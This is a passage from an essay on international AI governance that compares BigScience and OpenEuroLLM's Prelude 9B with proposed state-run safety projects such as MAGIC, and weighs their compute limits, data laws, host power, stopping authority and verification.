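BigScience depended on one supercomputer, Jean Zay. OpenEuroLLM has five supercomputing centres as partners, but it still had to apply for computing time in instalments. Jan Hajič, who leads the project, lists 3 million GPU hours on the Italian machine Leonardo for May to November 2025, and 1.5 million on LUMI in Finland. That December, OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of over 10 million GPU hours on four machines, about ten times what BigScience used to train its model, BLOOM. In March 2026 the consortium said it would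 still need more.

OpenEuroLLM's *OELLM's Deliverables* set 31 July 2026 as the date for the first models. The consortium had released some small reference models by then, but it announced Prelude 9B, which it calls its first official model, on 2 December, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026). That was about 22 months after the project began, while BigScience took about 18 months to release BLOOM, which has nearly twenty times as many parameters. Public funding and formal contracts clearly didn't make the consortium fast, though the comparison is a little unfair because OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on about 10 trillion tokens of text and spent its first year building shared datasets and software.

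Prelude covers 35 languages, although English, mathematics and code make up 80% of its training data. The consortium reports that Prelude ranks among the strongest open models it compared on multilingual tests. The training data also draws on the StarCoder collection, so it probably has the same outdated opt-outs.

The consortium has published Prelude's code, training logs, intermediate checkpoints and most of its training data, with the final phase's data still to come. Safety researchers could use these much as they use Pythia. But OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* warns that the model has had no safety training and doesn't refuse harmful requests. OpenEuroLLM is therefore good evidence about building a model across borders, but not yet much evidence about doing safety research that way.

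Prelude also shows how strict MAGIC would be. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations anywhere else. The standard formula for training gives

6 × 9 billion parameters × 10 trillion tokens = 5.4 × 10²³ operations

This is just over half the limit. A model twice Prelude's size, trained on the same amount of text, would be illegal outside MAGIC, so the limit would probably rule out the larger model that OpenEuroLLM plans to build next. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the limit to fall over time as developers learned to do more with less computing power.

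### Would the open projects' problems return?

BigScience struggled with a fixed training slot, dependence on one host, differing data laws, and slow consensus. States could avoid some of these problems, but which ones depends on the proposal.

MAGIC or a European CERN for AI would own its computers, so it could postpone a training run until the data was clean. The AI Safety Project would have to test a company's model between the end of training and release. That period can be very short, so the project's results could come as late as those on Kimi K3 did.

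In the AI Safety Project, the companies would have the kind of power that Hugging Face had over BigScience, since they could threaten to withdraw their models. With MAGIC, the danger would come from the host country, which would control the site and its electricity supply. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. They also consider splitting the work among fewer than ten laboratories, which would reduce any one host's power but make secrets harder to protect. Unhappy BigScience volunteers could leave and train another model, but MAGIC's members would have agreed to forbid that.

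**Data laws.** BigScience never fully set up its regional data hosts. A European laboratory would find this easier because its members already share most of their privacy rules. A global one would have to decide, for instance, whether researchers studying how a model manipulates people could read private conversations from users in another country. Joint work on verification would need far less personal data. The Network mostly avoided the problem by using public tasks.

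Countries can take time to reach consensus when they are writing guidance, but not when a model in training shows a dangerous ability. MAGIC would need someone with the authority to stop a run immediately. Members could make stopping easy and restarting hard, for example by requiring a large majority to resume. A country that was losing influence could then use its right to stop the work as a bargaining tool, so this rule would need limits.

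Supporters of these proposals can fairly reply that governments, unlike BigScience's volunteers, can hire permanent staff, buy computers and keep a project going for decades, as they have with CERN. Governments can also pass laws requiring companies to give safety researchers access to their models, which no volunteer community could do. That access would remove the AI Safety Project's biggest weakness.

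The reply is convincing about money, staff and companies that a government can regulate, but less so about relations between governments. A country can fine a company that hides a model, but other countries have no comparable power over a major state that leaves or violates a treaty. They could cut off its chip supply if they controlled the supply and agreed to act together. OpenEuroLLM's delays also suggest that coordinating twenty organisations takes work even when they have public money and their governments are on good terms.

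Joint tests and verification research would therefore be a sensible start, because they require the least trust and are useful even if nothing larger follows. A safety laboratory with a legal right to study companies' models could come next, perhaps among countries that already work together in the Network. MAGIC's ban would depend on members being able to detect a secret training run in a rival's data centre, but Bucknall and colleagues say the methods for verifying computing use are still at an early stage.
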